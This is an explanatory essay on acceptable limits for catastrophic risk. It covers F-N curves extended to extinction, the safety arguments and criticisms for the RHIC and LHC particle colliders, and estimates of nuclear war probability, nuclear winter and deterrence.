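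The slope expresses how much worse a regulator thinks it is for people to die together than separately. At a slope of -1, an accident that kills 10 times as many people must be 10 times rarer, so deaths multiplied by frequency stays the same. At -2, it must be 100 times rarer. In 1980, the American advisory committee proposed a power of 1.2 for early deaths, which is equivalent to a slope of -1.2. The Commission's goals did not include this extra weight for larger accidents.

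One reason for a steep slope is that large accidents do damage that a death toll leaves out. They can make land uninhabitable, ruin a regional economy and destroy trust in an industry. But a regulator could count those losses separately without making the slope steeper.

Griesmeyer and Okrent report a more practical objection, which the British engineer J. H. Bowen raised in 1975. He thought a very low limit for large accidents would be difficult to meet, and that proving a plant met it would be even harder. After a disaster, nobody could easily tell whether society had been unlucky or had trusted a bad calculation. Bowen therefore wanted to keep the same limit for large accidents but require much greater confidence that a plant met it. His proposal addresses model error, which a steeper slope does not.

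### Extending the curve to everybody

No regulator designed an F-N curve for human extinction, but one can be extrapolated from the British anchor of 50 deaths once in 5,000 years. Eight billion deaths is 160 million times 50. With a slope of -1, extinction must therefore be 160 million times rarer than once in 5,000 years, or about 1 in 800 billion a year. With a slope of -2, that factor applies twice, and the limit falls to about 1 in 10^20 a year.

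| Slope | Yearly limit for 500 deaths | Yearly limit for 8 billion deaths |
|---|---|---|
| -1 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 8 × 10^11 |
| -1.2 | 1 in 79,000 | 1 in 3 × 10^13 |
| -1.5 | 1 in 160,000 | 1 in 10^16 |
| -2 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 10^20 |

The choice of slope changes the limit by a factor of 10 for an accident that kills 500 people and by a factor of 160 million for extinction. A regulator choosing a slope for chemical plants would have had no reason to consider that difference, so the limits derived from steeper slopes are weak evidence of what society would tolerate.

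The figure for a slope of -1 has a clearer justification, because it only requires treating each death equally. The anchor allows 0.01 expected deaths a year (50 ÷ 5,000), which equals a 1 in 800 billion annual chance of killing 8 billion people. But the anchor applies to a single site. If a country allowed the same risk at each of 1,400 sites and gave the whole allowance to one technology, the limit on extinction risk would rise to about 1 in 570 million a year. A technology that benefits the whole world might justify a larger allowance still. The limit could also be too loose, because the calculation counts only people now alive, and Kent proposed an even stricter limit for particle colliders.

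Even 1 in 570 million is much stricter than the limits for individuals. A yearly extinction risk just below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable under the British limits for individuals, but its expected loss is about 800,000 times the maximum under the societal anchor with a slope of -1. Britain can use both rules because a chemical plant endangers only its neighbours, and the rules conflict only when a hazard threatens everybody.

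Fault trees could not show that any technology met a limit of 1 in 800 billion, because the chance of an error in the model would be far larger. Showing this would take a different kind of argument, perhaps one like Hans Bethe's appeal to the stars, which did not depend on listing every possible failure. A regulator could also forbid the activity without calculating its risk. HSE left this option open for ordinary industry, writing that society regards some risks as unacceptable because their consequences are too extreme, "however small the likelihood".

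## Particle colliders and how small a risk of destroying the Earth must be

In 2000 the Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, part of the US Department of Energy, started the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). The machine strips the electrons from gold atoms and smashes the nuclei together at almost the speed of light, which for an instant recreates the kind of matter that existed just after the Big Bang. Before it started, physicists had to consider whether it might destroy the Earth. Fault trees were no help, because the feared disaster did not require any part of the machine to fail. Instead, the physicists looked for places where the same kind of collision had already happened naturally, much as Bethe had pointed to the stars.

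Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, traces the public alarm to an attempt at reassurance. In 1999 a reader of *Scientific American*, Walter Wagner, asked whether the Brookhaven collider might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it could not, but that it might produce "strangelets". He compared them to ice-nine, a substance in a Kurt Vonnegut novel that freezes the world's oceans, though he called such a disaster "not plausible". That July *The Sunday Times* ran the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth". According to *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008), the article also mentioned that Brookhaven's director had appointed a committee to investigate. Wilczek was one of the committee's four members.

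### How a strangelet could consume the Earth

Protons and neutrons are made of up and down quarks. Strange matter would contain strange quarks as well. Nobody has observed it, but some physicists have suggested that it might be more stable than ordinary matter. A strangelet is a small lump of strange matter.

*Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) describes how a negatively charged strangelet might destroy the Earth. It would attract and absorb a positively charged nucleus, growing larger and possibly becoming positive. It could then become negative again by capturing electrons, and absorb another nucleus. Once heavy enough, it would sink to the centre of the Earth and keep growing until the whole planet was a ball about 100 metres in radius. A positive strangelet in the collider's walls would be harmless because it would repel other nuclei.

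Several unlikely things must all be true for this to happen. Strange matter must be stable, small strangelets must be able to carry a negative charge, and RHIC must be able to make one. The strangelet must then survive long enough to come to rest, and keep growing without turning into a harmless form. The committee's revised report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, treats production as one of the least likely steps. Strangelets would be cold and dense, while the collisions are extremely hot, so making one would be like making an ice cube in a furnace. Extrapolating from earlier experiments, the committee calculated that a typical negative strangelet would appear once in 10^46 collisions. RHIC was due to produce 2 × 10^11 collisions in ten years, so the chance of making one in that time was about 2 in 10^35.

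That would settle the question if the theory were certain. But the committee acknowledged that physicists can predict complicated events only imperfectly from the theory of quarks, so it also looked for evidence that depended less on theory.

### The Moon and the stars

Fast nuclei from space, or cosmic rays, constantly strike the Moon, which has no atmosphere to stop them. Jaffe and colleagues calculated that about 10^28 sufficiently energetic collisions between iron nuclei have occurred on its surface in 5 billion years. They reduced this to 10^22 to allow for strangelets that would break up before coming to rest. If a collision had much more than a 1 in 10^22 chance of making a dangerous strangelet, the Moon would probably no longer exist. Multiplying that chance by RHIC's 2 × 10^11 collisions over ten years gives a total risk of at most 2 in 10^11.

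This result relies on iron collisions at the energy of an older, less powerful accelerator. The limit becomes weaker when the collisions are more like RHIC's, because cosmic rays with higher energies are rarer and those as heavy as gold are rarer still. If only heavy nuclei at RHIC's energy count, the Moon's survival gives no useful limit.

Dar and his two co-authors, all affiliated with CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, saw another gap in the argument from cosmic rays hitting the Moon. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus there, any strangelet it produces flies on at great speed and may break up in the soil. RHIC's beams meet head-on, so a strangelet might emerge almost at rest and survive. So they considered the rare head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space. Slow strangelets made there would drift in the gas until it formed a star, then destroy the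 star in something like a supernova. Astronomers see fewer than about five supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years. From this, Dar and his colleagues derived an upper limit on the risk of 2 in 10^9 for each year that RHIC ran, or 2 in 10^8 over ten years.

| Natural collisions used as evidence | Highest risk over ten years | Expected deaths at that risk |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron on the Moon, lower energy | 2 in 10^11 | 0.12 |
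| Gold-like nuclei on iron on the Moon, lower energy | 2 in 10^6 | 12,000 |
| Iron on iron on the Moon, RHIC energy | 1 in 10^5 | 60,000 |
| Gold-like nuclei on iron on the Moon, RHIC energy | no limit | no limit |
| Heavy nuclei colliding in space | 2 in 10^8 | 120 |

The argument from supernovae also has a gap. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, considers strangelets that last longer than a millionth of a second but less than a million years, which would have time to start consuming the Earth but in space would decay before a star could form around them. Jaffe and colleagues thought such assumptions contrived, and pointed out that a gap in the evidence does not make a strangelet any more likely. They were right, but filling the gap means relying on theory again, and physicists had looked at the Moon and stars in order to rely on it less.

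### Kent's criticism

The committee said in the first version of its report that limits as weak as 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". Dar and colleagues concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". But a risk of 2 in 10^9 a year gives about a 63 per cent chance of destroying the Earth over 500 million years. After Kent objected, the committee removed its remark about a comfortable margin, tightened its limits tenfold and declined to say what risk would be acceptable.

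Kent distinguishes a risk bound, which is a proven upper limit on a probability, from an estimate of the probability itself. The figure of 2 in 10^8 is a bound on the risk that RHIC would destroy the Earth. The true risk could be zero, and if current theory is correct, it is. Kent asks whether we would go ahead if we knew that the risk was equal to the bound. If not, the bound is not enough reassurance by itself, though it might be when combined with other arguments.

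The lunar bounds are also weaker than they appear. They are set at the rate at which cosmic rays would have made, on average, one dangerous strangelet on the Moon so far. At that rate, the Moon would still have had a 37 per cent chance of surviving. For 95 per cent confidence, the bounds would have to be three times as high.

A risk of 2 in 10^8 sounds trivial for one person, since it is similar to an American's yearly risk of dying in a shark attack. But multiplied by the 6 billion people then alive, it comes to 120 expected deaths. Alvaro De Rújula, who led the CERN group, called this multiplication "absurd". Kent replied that the government plainly would not have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people. If people are averse to risk, as is usually assumed, a gamble with everyone's life is at least as bad as a certainty of losing the same expected number of lives.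 De Rújula could fairly object that 120 is only an upper limit, but a limit that allows for 120 expected deaths does not show that RHIC is safe.

Kent next compared the bounds with British rules for nuclear waste. The National Radiological Protection Board wanted operators to keep reducing the yearly risk to the most exposed people until it was below 1 in a million. Kent assumed that a typical accident would kill about five people, so the rule allows about 5 in a million expected deaths a year. Dividing by the world's population of 6 billion gives a limit on extinction risk of roughly 1 in 10^15 a year, and Kent thought the risk should be far below even that.

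This limit is over a thousand times stricter than the 1 in 800 billion extrapolated from the British benchmark for industrial accidents. It also depends on using five people in the calculation. The Board's rule protects individuals, and the most exposed group can include a few hundred people. Using 300 people instead of five would make the limit 60 times looser, but none of the strangelet bounds would meet even that limit.

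Everything so far counts only people now alive. Kent supposed that 10 billion people might live on the Earth at any time for another billion years, each for a century. That is 10^17 future lives, or 10 million times the present population, and counting them tightens his limit to far below 1 in 10^22 a year. He left out settlement of other planets, which would make the number of lives far larger. He found some support for counting future people in the waste rules, which give them at least the same protection as those alive now. But those rules protect people who will exist and might be harmed. They don't cover whether it is also a loss if people never come to exist, and Kent admitted that it was difficult to say who would bear that loss.

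### Objections to such strict limits

The most serious objection to Kent's limits is that they leave out the experiment's possible benefits. Kent replied that his comparison with 120 certain deaths already takes the benefits into account, because people who knew what RHIC was for would still reject running it if 120 people were certain to die. For his stricter limits, he conceded that basic research has some small chance of leading to a discovery that saves many future lives, and that this chance might well be greater than 1 in 10^15. Such benefits could justify taking a risk, but they could not support the laboratories' claim that the risk was negligible.

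The American judge Richard Posner also weighed the benefits, and reached a harsher conclusion. As Johnson reports, he thought RHIC served mainly to satisfy scientific curiosity. If nobody could say how society as a whole gained from it, even a slight risk of global catastrophe was a compelling reason to stop funding it. A rough calculation shows how much this test depends on which upper bound on the risk is used. At 10 million dollars for each expected death, the risk would cost at most 1.2 million dollars under the strictest lunar bound, 1.2 billion under the supernova bound and 600 billion under the weakest lunar bound. The first figure is small for a major laboratory, but the last would be hard to justify for any experiment. Posner's test also works against basic research in general, because its benefits are hard to name in advance.

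Critics also told Kent that his limits were unworkable, because applying them consistently would stop many ordinary activities too. He answered that nobody had tried to apply them. Brookhaven could have paid for more theoretical work and begun with cautious experiments that tested the new physics, and he thought this would almost certainly have tightened the bounds on the risk a great deal. He added that people could reconsider a policy if it proved impossible to apply. This answer is reasonable for a collider, which can wait a few years with little loss, but less so for something people urgently need.

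Others said that people value more than survival, and that since many people accept danger for the sake of pleasure, perhaps humanity should too. Kent agreed that this was arguable, but thought that policymakers count lives because people agree more about the value of lives than about anything else. Another reply is that almost nobody exposed to a collider's risk has consented to it, unlike people who choose dangerous pleasures for themselves.

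Officials at CERN and Brookhaven discussed a more specific standard, known as the asteroid test, under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid impact. An asteroid 10 kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years. Allowing for the chance that some people would survive, the natural risk of extinction is about 1 in 10^9 a year. The strictest lunar bound on the risk from colliders is well below this, at 2 in 10^12 a year. The supernova bound is slightly too high to pass the test, and the weakest lunar bound is a thousand times too high.

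Kent did not find the asteroid test reasonable, though he knew that many thoughtful people did. Nobody would excuse an industry that killed 10,000 people a year just because far more die naturally. People also have not simply accepted the asteroid risk, since governments look for dangerous asteroids and scientists study ways to deflect them.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

All these limits assume that the calculation being compared with them is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what happens if it might not be. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. The disaster can happen either when the argument is sound or when it is flawed. These two cases cannot both be true, so we can add their probabilities:

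P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here P(X | A) is the probability of the disaster if the argument is sound. A safety report gives only this number, but people need P(X), the overall probability of the disaster.

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at 1 in a billion, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed. The total risk also depends on the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, which Ord and his co-authors take to be 1 in 1,000 as well. The case where the argument is sound adds 0.999 × 10^-9 to the total, or almost exactly 1 in a billion. The case where it is flawed adds 0.001 × 0.001, or 1 in a million. The total is just over 1 in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

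A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers which estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Physics may be more reliable, but the supernova argument had about 30 steps, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 per cent chance of at least one error. The arithmetic could be wrong, the model could leave something out, as the model for the Castle Bravo nuclear test did, or the theory behind the model could be wrong. Lord Kelvin wrongly calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay was heating it.

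Physicists had also asked whether a collision might tip empty space into a state of lower energy, a change that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Jaffe and colleagues counted cosmic-ray collisions throughout the part of the universe that could have affected us and put the chance at RHIC below 2 in 10^26, which meets even Kent's strictest limit. In 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that nobody would be here to notice if such a change had reached the Earth, so our survival is poor evidence that it is rare. Their corrected bound for accelerators was 1 in 10^12 a year, which does not meet Kent's limits. The supernova argument does not have this problem, because astronomers would survive to see distant stars explode.

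The formula's weak point is that there is usually no evidence for the chance of disaster if the argument fails. If that chance were 1 in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the total in the example would only double, to 2 in a billion. A flaw in an argument for safety leaves us with whatever we had reason to believe before, and is not itself a reason to expect disaster. For strangelets to destroy the Earth, at least three unlikely conditions would still have to hold. If each had a 1 in 100 chance and they were independent, the chance of all three would be 1 in a million. But they are probably not independent, because physicists' reasons for doubting each one rest on the same theory of quarks.

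Some readers worried that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove with certainty that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues replied that because there is no plausible way for dropping a pencil to end the world, not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. A related objection, known as Pascal's mugging, is that if tiny probabilities matter whenever the disaster is large enough, a person could block almost anything by claiming that it risks a large enough disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that this objection has little relevance to AI, where the claimed probabilities are far from tiny.

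### The Large Hadron Collider

CERN faced the same questions before it started the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in 2008. The collider would also smash lead nuclei together, at about 30 times RHIC's energy. Dar and colleagues had already warned that their margin of safety would be about 50,000 times smaller at the LHC, which would weaken their main bound of 2 in 10^8 to about 1 in 1,000 over ten years. They advised CERN to find better arguments. Most public concern, though, was about black holes.

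CERN's safety case that year drew on an analysis by the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, which Ord and colleagues praise for using several arguments in succession. Several physical theories predict that a tiny black hole would evaporate at once. If that is wrong, cosmic rays would have been making lasting black holes in the Earth for billions of years. Any that kept an electric charge would have stopped here, and we would already know whether they were dangerous. The LHC could pose a new danger only if black holes lost their charge, because neutral ones made by cosmic rays would fly straight through the planet. But known physics suggests that a black hole unable to evaporate could not lose its charge either.

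If that is wrong too, white dwarfs and neutron stars provide a further check. They are dense enough to stop even neutral black holes, and any that could consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed these stars long before they reached the ages astronomers observe. Black holes that grew more slowly would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it. Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever".

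If each of the three arguments had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be 1 in a billion. Ord and colleagues instead allowed a 1 in 10,000 chance that the whole safety case was flawed. If it was flawed, the chance of disaster would have to be below 0.15 per cent for the LHC to cause no more than 1,000 expected deaths. They thought it too bold to assume this without further argument, and wanted more work done before the collider started. That seems somewhat too pessimistic, because the LHC would first have to make black holes, and a mistake in the safety case does not make that more likely. But their limit of 1,000 expected deaths was lenient. A limit of one would require a chance below 0.00015 per cent.

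Giddings and Mangano published no probability. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano later spoke of a probability of less than 1 in 10^40. Either that figure or 1 in 10^20 would add practically nothing in the formula, so almost all the remaining risk comes from the chance that the physicists were wrong.

### Who should judge the experiment

The people best able to find such mistakes often have a stake in the answer. Posner observed that every member of Brookhaven's committee either planned to take part in RHIC's research or wanted its results for theoretical work. CERN was planning its own heavy-ion experiment, which a delay at Brookhaven might have harmed. One committee member, Robert Jaffe, told a student newspaper that the laboratory's director had to respond to an "absurd" safety question to protect the laboratory's reputation. These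 interests don't show that the physics was wrong, and they don't determine what a scientist will conclude. For example, CERN helped to fund Kent's critique.

Johnson worries that American law leaves the decision with the agency that wants to run the experiment. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration often act against private companies over a 1 in a million chance of killing one person. The Department of Energy, which regulates its own research, started RHIC after its laboratory's committee had described an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on the chance of killing everyone as comfortable. The department's predecessors had buried radioactive waste in cardboard boxes and injected people with plutonium without their knowledge. In the 1990s a task force of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission recommended outside regulation of the department, but the effort stalled.

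By 2016 RHIC had run for 15 years instead of the planned ten. It had also collided copper and uranium, and upgrades allowed many times more collisions than the original design. The bounds weaken in proportion to the number of collisions, but Johnson found no new safety assessment. Physicists at Brookhaven told him that past collisions had caused "no issue". That is weak evidence, because a strangelet might take many years to grow large enough to notice.

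Courts have done little to fill the gap. Wagner sued over RHIC in 1999 and again in 2000, but neither case led to a ruling on whether the risk was acceptable. The main law that lets people sue the federal government for negligence offers only compensation after the harm, which would be too late if the Earth were destroyed. Johnson wants judges to hear such cases before an experiment begins, without deferring to the agency. Judges know less physics, but their careers don't depend on the result, and they are used to questioning experts. They could also hear from a team assigned to find flaws in the safety case, which Kent recommends. They would still have to decide how small the risk must be, and the asteroid test allows a risk a million times higher than Kent's limit for people now alive.

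## Nuclear war, a risk with no agreed limit

Published estimates of the yearly chance of nuclear war between the United States and Russia run from about 1 in 5,000 to several in 100. For comparison, critics of particle colliders argued over whether an upper limit on the risk of 2 in a billion a year was low enough. No nuclear-armed government has published the highest chance of nuclear war it would accept.

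American military planners did propose limits for a smaller danger, the accidental explosion of one of their own nuclear weapons. Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford, describes their method in *Hellman analysis of 1957 Army report on acceptable risk*. Analysts listed the major American catastrophes of the previous 50 years, worked out what size of nuclear explosion would have done as much damage, and plotted size against frequency. The country had survived those disasters, so they inferred it could survive accidental explosions at a similar rate. Their plot was close to an F-N curve, a decade before Farmer drew his line for reactors.

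On the website of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Hellman applied the same criterion to full-scale nuclear war and got a limit of about 0.0005 per cent a year, or one war in 200,000 years. He estimated that the actual risk was at least 100 times higher. He also acknowledged that the criterion is open to question. Surviving ordinary disasters is indeed poor evidence that a country could survive a nuclear war.

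The United States still certifies its nuclear weapons against numerical criteria, as Rowan explains in *A Perfect Record*, but has no such criterion for the chance that a president will decide to use them. One reason is that nobody could enforce a limit, since no authority stands above the governments that own the weapons in the way a regulator can close a reactor. Deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate, also depends on some risk of war. In a crisis, governments sometimes raise that risk on purpose to make the other side back down, and a promise to keep it below a fixed number would weaken the threat. For decades there was also no estimate to compare with a limit. When Hellman published *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* in 2008, he could find no earlier risk analysis of deterrence.

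### What eighty years without nuclear war can prove

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. If the risk is the same every year, the cumulative risk still grows over time.

| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of 80 years without one | Chance of at least one in the next century |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 45% | 63% |
| 3% | 9% | 95% |
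| 10% | 0.02% | over 99.9% |

The record is strong evidence against a risk of 10 per cent a year. But it is only about twice as likely at a risk of 0.01 per cent as at 1 per cent, so it barely helps us choose between those two figures. With 95 per cent confidence, it rules out only risks above about 3.7 per cent a year. Ruling out risks above 0.01 per cent at the same confidence would take about 30,000 years without a war.

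Even 80 years is an overestimate, because the Soviet Union had no bomb until 1949 and needed more time after that to build an arsenal that could destroy the United States. The risk has also varied, and it peaked during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

Hellman (2020), in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, used the record of 60 years of mutual deterrence without failure to set an upper limit on the annual risk. At 10 per cent a year, the chance of surviving those 60 years would have been less than 1 in 500. He thought 0.1 per cent was too low, because it would mean that present policies could continue for about 1,000 years before they failed. He therefore estimated the risk at about 1 per cent a year, within a range of 0.3 to 3 per cent. The lower limit rests on intuition. Most of the roughly 1,000 people he informally asked shared it, but they could be wrong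 about something that has never happened.

### Near misses and fault trees

Near misses happen more often than wars, so they offer more evidence. On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. A crew member later said that the captain thought war might already have begun and ordered his men to arm the torpedo, but then relented. The same day, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace. The fighters that took off to escort it home carried nuclear missiles, and only the pilots' discipline kept them from firing.

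Such stories are hard to turn into a probability. Hellman reports that President Kennedy put the odds of war during the crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even", while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at 1 in 100. Every near miss ended without a war. People can conclude from the submarine incident either that the world was lucky or that officers tend to hold back when it matters, and one case isn't enough to tell which is right.

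In 2008, Hellman estimated the risk of nuclear war by multiplying the chances of each step along one path, a new crisis over Cuba. *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009) gives most of his numbers. He counted three events in about 50 years that could have started such a crisis, or 6 per cent a year: the American missiles placed in Turkey, a threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and plans for missile defences in eastern Europe. Only the first led to a crisis, so he put the chance that such an event would do so at 33 per cent. He gave a 10 to 50 per cent chance that a crisis would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon. His final range of 0.02 to 0.5 per cent a year implies the same 10 to 50 per cent chance that the use of one weapon would lead to full-scale war (0.06 × 0.33 × 0.1 × 0.1 is about 0.0002). The whole width of the final range comes from these last two steps,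 which are the least certain. He expected the total risk to be higher, because he had left out every path that didn't involve Cuba.

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses a fault tree to model a different path, in which American or Russian leaders mistake a false alarm for an attack and launch what they believe is a counter-attack. The paper uses real data for the first step. From 1977 to 1983, American officers met 43 to 255 times a year to examine a possible sign of attack. Six alarms in those seven years were serious enough for a higher-level conference. For a war to follow, such an alarm must also reach the president, who must then decide to launch.

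The last two steps have no recorded failures, so Barrett and colleagues used a statistical rule. If something has never happened in n opportunities, the rule gives it an average probability of 1/(n + 2). After ten false alarms without a launch, for example, the rule gives the next false alarm a 1 in 12 chance of causing a launch. The rule sensibly avoids treating a launch as impossible, but it produces a high probability from very little information when there have been few opportunities.

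Barrett and colleagues' median estimate was 0.9 per cent a year and their mean was 2 per cent, with a 90 per cent range from 0.02 to 7 per cent. The top of that range is hard to believe, since at 7 per cent a year the chance of avoiding a war for the last 50 years would have been under 3 per cent. About half of the risk came from crises, although the model assumed that the two countries would be in crisis for less than one day a year on average. Barrett and colleagues warned that some of their probabilities were probably too high, but that the model also left out many ways a war could start.

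Such a model may be more useful for comparing ways to reduce the risk. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to check an alarm, and the model's median estimate of the risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent a year. This reduction is a good reason to move the submarines even if both figures are several times too high.

Asking experts gives no firmer answer. Barrett and colleagues used a survey by Senator Richard Lugar, which asked security experts for the chance of a nuclear attack anywhere in the world within ten years. On a scale from zero to certainty, the most common answer, 5 per cent, made up only 23 per cent of responses. Most respondents were also thinking of terrorists, who would probably kill only a tiny fraction of the people that a full-scale war would. Hellman's proposal later prompted Congress to order a study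 of how to estimate nuclear risk. In *Reflections*, Scouras considered historical cases, expert judgement, fault trees and the theory of complex systems, and concluded that none was sufficient alone.

### From burning cities to famine

*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a National Academies report requested by Congress, describes how a nuclear war could harm countries far from the fighting. The flash of a nuclear explosion ignites materials kilometres away, and the blast starts more fires among the wreckage. If there is enough to burn, the fires can merge into a firestorm that lifts soot high into the air. Rain and settling remove soot from the lower atmosphere within weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay for years, blocking sunlight and cooling the land below until crops fail.

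In 2022, scientists who study climate, crops and fisheries modelled six wars of different sizes. The table shows three of them. The first two are wars between India and Pakistan, and the third involves the United States, its allies, Russia and China.

| Soot in the stratosphere | Weapons used on cities | Direct deaths | People without food by the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
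| 47 million tonnes | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 million tonnes | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

After the largest war, the calories produced by the world's main crops fall by about 90 per cent within three to four years. The last column assumes that countries stop trading food and that people eat half of the grain now fed to livestock. The result depends heavily on these assumptions. After the 47-million-tonne war, there would be enough food for everybody if people ate all the crops now used as feed, wasted nothing and shared it equally worldwide. Such cooperation is hard to imagine after a nuclear war, but people's behaviour alone accounts for the range from no deaths from hunger to 2.5 billion.

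The largest scenario also uses a lot of weapons. The Academies' committee treated 2,000 warheads as a plausible number for a large war, and assumed that countries would fire only about half of their stockpiles and keep the rest in reserve.

The main scientific dispute is about how much soot a nuclear war would put into the stratosphere. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) reports that scientists largely agree that a great deal of soot there would cool the whole planet. Researchers at universities and civilian agencies mostly expect severe cooling, while those at Livermore and Los Alamos, the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, mostly doubt it. The split goes back to the 1980s, when Edward Teller, who had raised the question of whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere, argued against the astronomer Carl Sagan that nobody could know how a nuclear war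 would change the climate.

Ross thinks the laboratories' interests have influenced their judgement. If a country's own attack could starve its people through the climate, its threat to strike first becomes less credible, and so does part of the case for new weapons. But many of the scientists who predict severe cooling want disarmament, and neither side's motives are evidence of how much soot a burning city produces.

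Large wildfires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 sent smoke into the stratosphere, where sunlight heated it and lifted it higher, as the models predict. However, the fires put at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot there, and the largest war in the 2022 modelling involves 7,500 times as much. The fires therefore support the models' predictions of how soot behaves at that height, but provide little evidence of how much soot modern cities would send up.

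The Academies' committee similarly judged that climate simulations are relatively robust but that much less is known about fires and how society would respond. It did no modelling of its own and gave no death toll. The figure of 5 billion deaths is best read as conditional on 150 million tonnes of soot reaching the stratosphere and trade collapsing. A United Nations panel is due to report on the same questions in 2027.

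### Why famine is not the same as extinction

Even the largest war in the 2022 modelling leaves roughly 1 billion of the 6.7 billion people modelled alive and with food. Australia and New Zealand suffer less than most countries, in Australia's case because its spring wheat yields fall little or even rise. For humanity to die out, something else would have to kill the survivors everywhere. Radioactive fallout, ultraviolet light passing through a damaged ozone layer, epidemics and fighting over food could all kill many more people. But the famine models leave these dangers out, Congress excluded fallout from the Academies' study, and neither the models nor the study examines whether any of them could kill all the survivors.

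The evidence for mass death is therefore much stronger than the evidence for extinction, and even the predicted mass death depends on disputed estimates of soot. This doesn't make the extinction risk negligible. If the yearly chance of a full-scale war is 1 per cent, and 1 such war in 1,000 would end in extinction (a figure chosen for illustration), the extinction risk is 1 in 100,000 a year. That is 10,000 times the natural risk from asteroids. To pass the asteroid test, we would need to be confident that fewer than 1 in 10 million wars would kill everybody, and no study of nuclear winter can support that.

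### Does deterrence justify the risk?

Governments with nuclear weapons accept the risk because they believe the weapons prevent large wars. James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, said in 2009 that the United States would need a strong deterrent "more or less in perpetuity". Another former defence secretary, Robert McNamara, believed that "the indefinite combination of human fallibility and nuclear weapons will destroy nations". Hellman argues that the choice between these two views depends on the yearly probability of nuclear war, and that even a rough estimate would help.

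Suppose that without nuclear weapons, a war as deadly as the Second World War, which killed about 70 million people, would happen every 50 years. Preventing these wars would save an average of 1.4 million lives a year. If a nuclear war would kill 5 billion people, the chance of one must be below about 0.03 per cent a year for deterrence to save more lives than it loses. If the sceptics about soot are right and only the 360 million direct deaths occur, the limit rises to about 0.4 per cent. Hellman's later estimate of 1 per cent is above both limits, but the lowest figure in his earlier range, 0.02 per cent, is below both.

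This calculation favours deterrence in one respect by assuming that the weapons prevent every such war. The evidence for that is weak. Two world wars began within 25 years of each other and none has begun since 1945, which suggests that something changed. But Europe also went 99 years without a general war before 1914, when nobody had nuclear weapons. Eighty years without a world war is too short a period to prove either that deterrence works or that nuclear war is unlikely.

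In another respect, the calculation understates the case for deterrence. It treats a world without nuclear arsenals as free of nuclear risk, although countries that knew how to build the weapons could race to rebuild them during a conventional war. It also assigns no value to preventing conquest, which matters a great deal to a country with a stronger neighbour.

### The prohibition treaty

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017 and in force since 2021, rejects this kind of calculation. It bans developing, testing, producing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, and it sets no probability below which keeping them is acceptable. According to Ross, its supporters based their case on "the unacceptable humanitarian consequences of nuclear violence", including the effects on the climate. The treaty applies the test of precaution or prohibition to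 weapons that already exist.

The treaty also gives a voice to people whose interests deterrence policy leaves out. In the famine models, most deaths occur in countries that took no part in the war and never agreed to run the risk. By November 2026 the treaty had 75 parties and another 26 signatories, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026).

None of the nuclear-armed states has joined, however, so the treaty has not removed any warheads. Its supporters answer that it makes the weapons less legitimate, and they point to South Africa, which built nuclear weapons and then destroyed them. South Africa shows that a country can disarm, but it did not face a nuclear-armed rival. The harder problem is that if one country disarms while its rival secretly keeps a few weapons, those weapons might be more likely to be used, and a ban on possession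 can't by itself rule that out.

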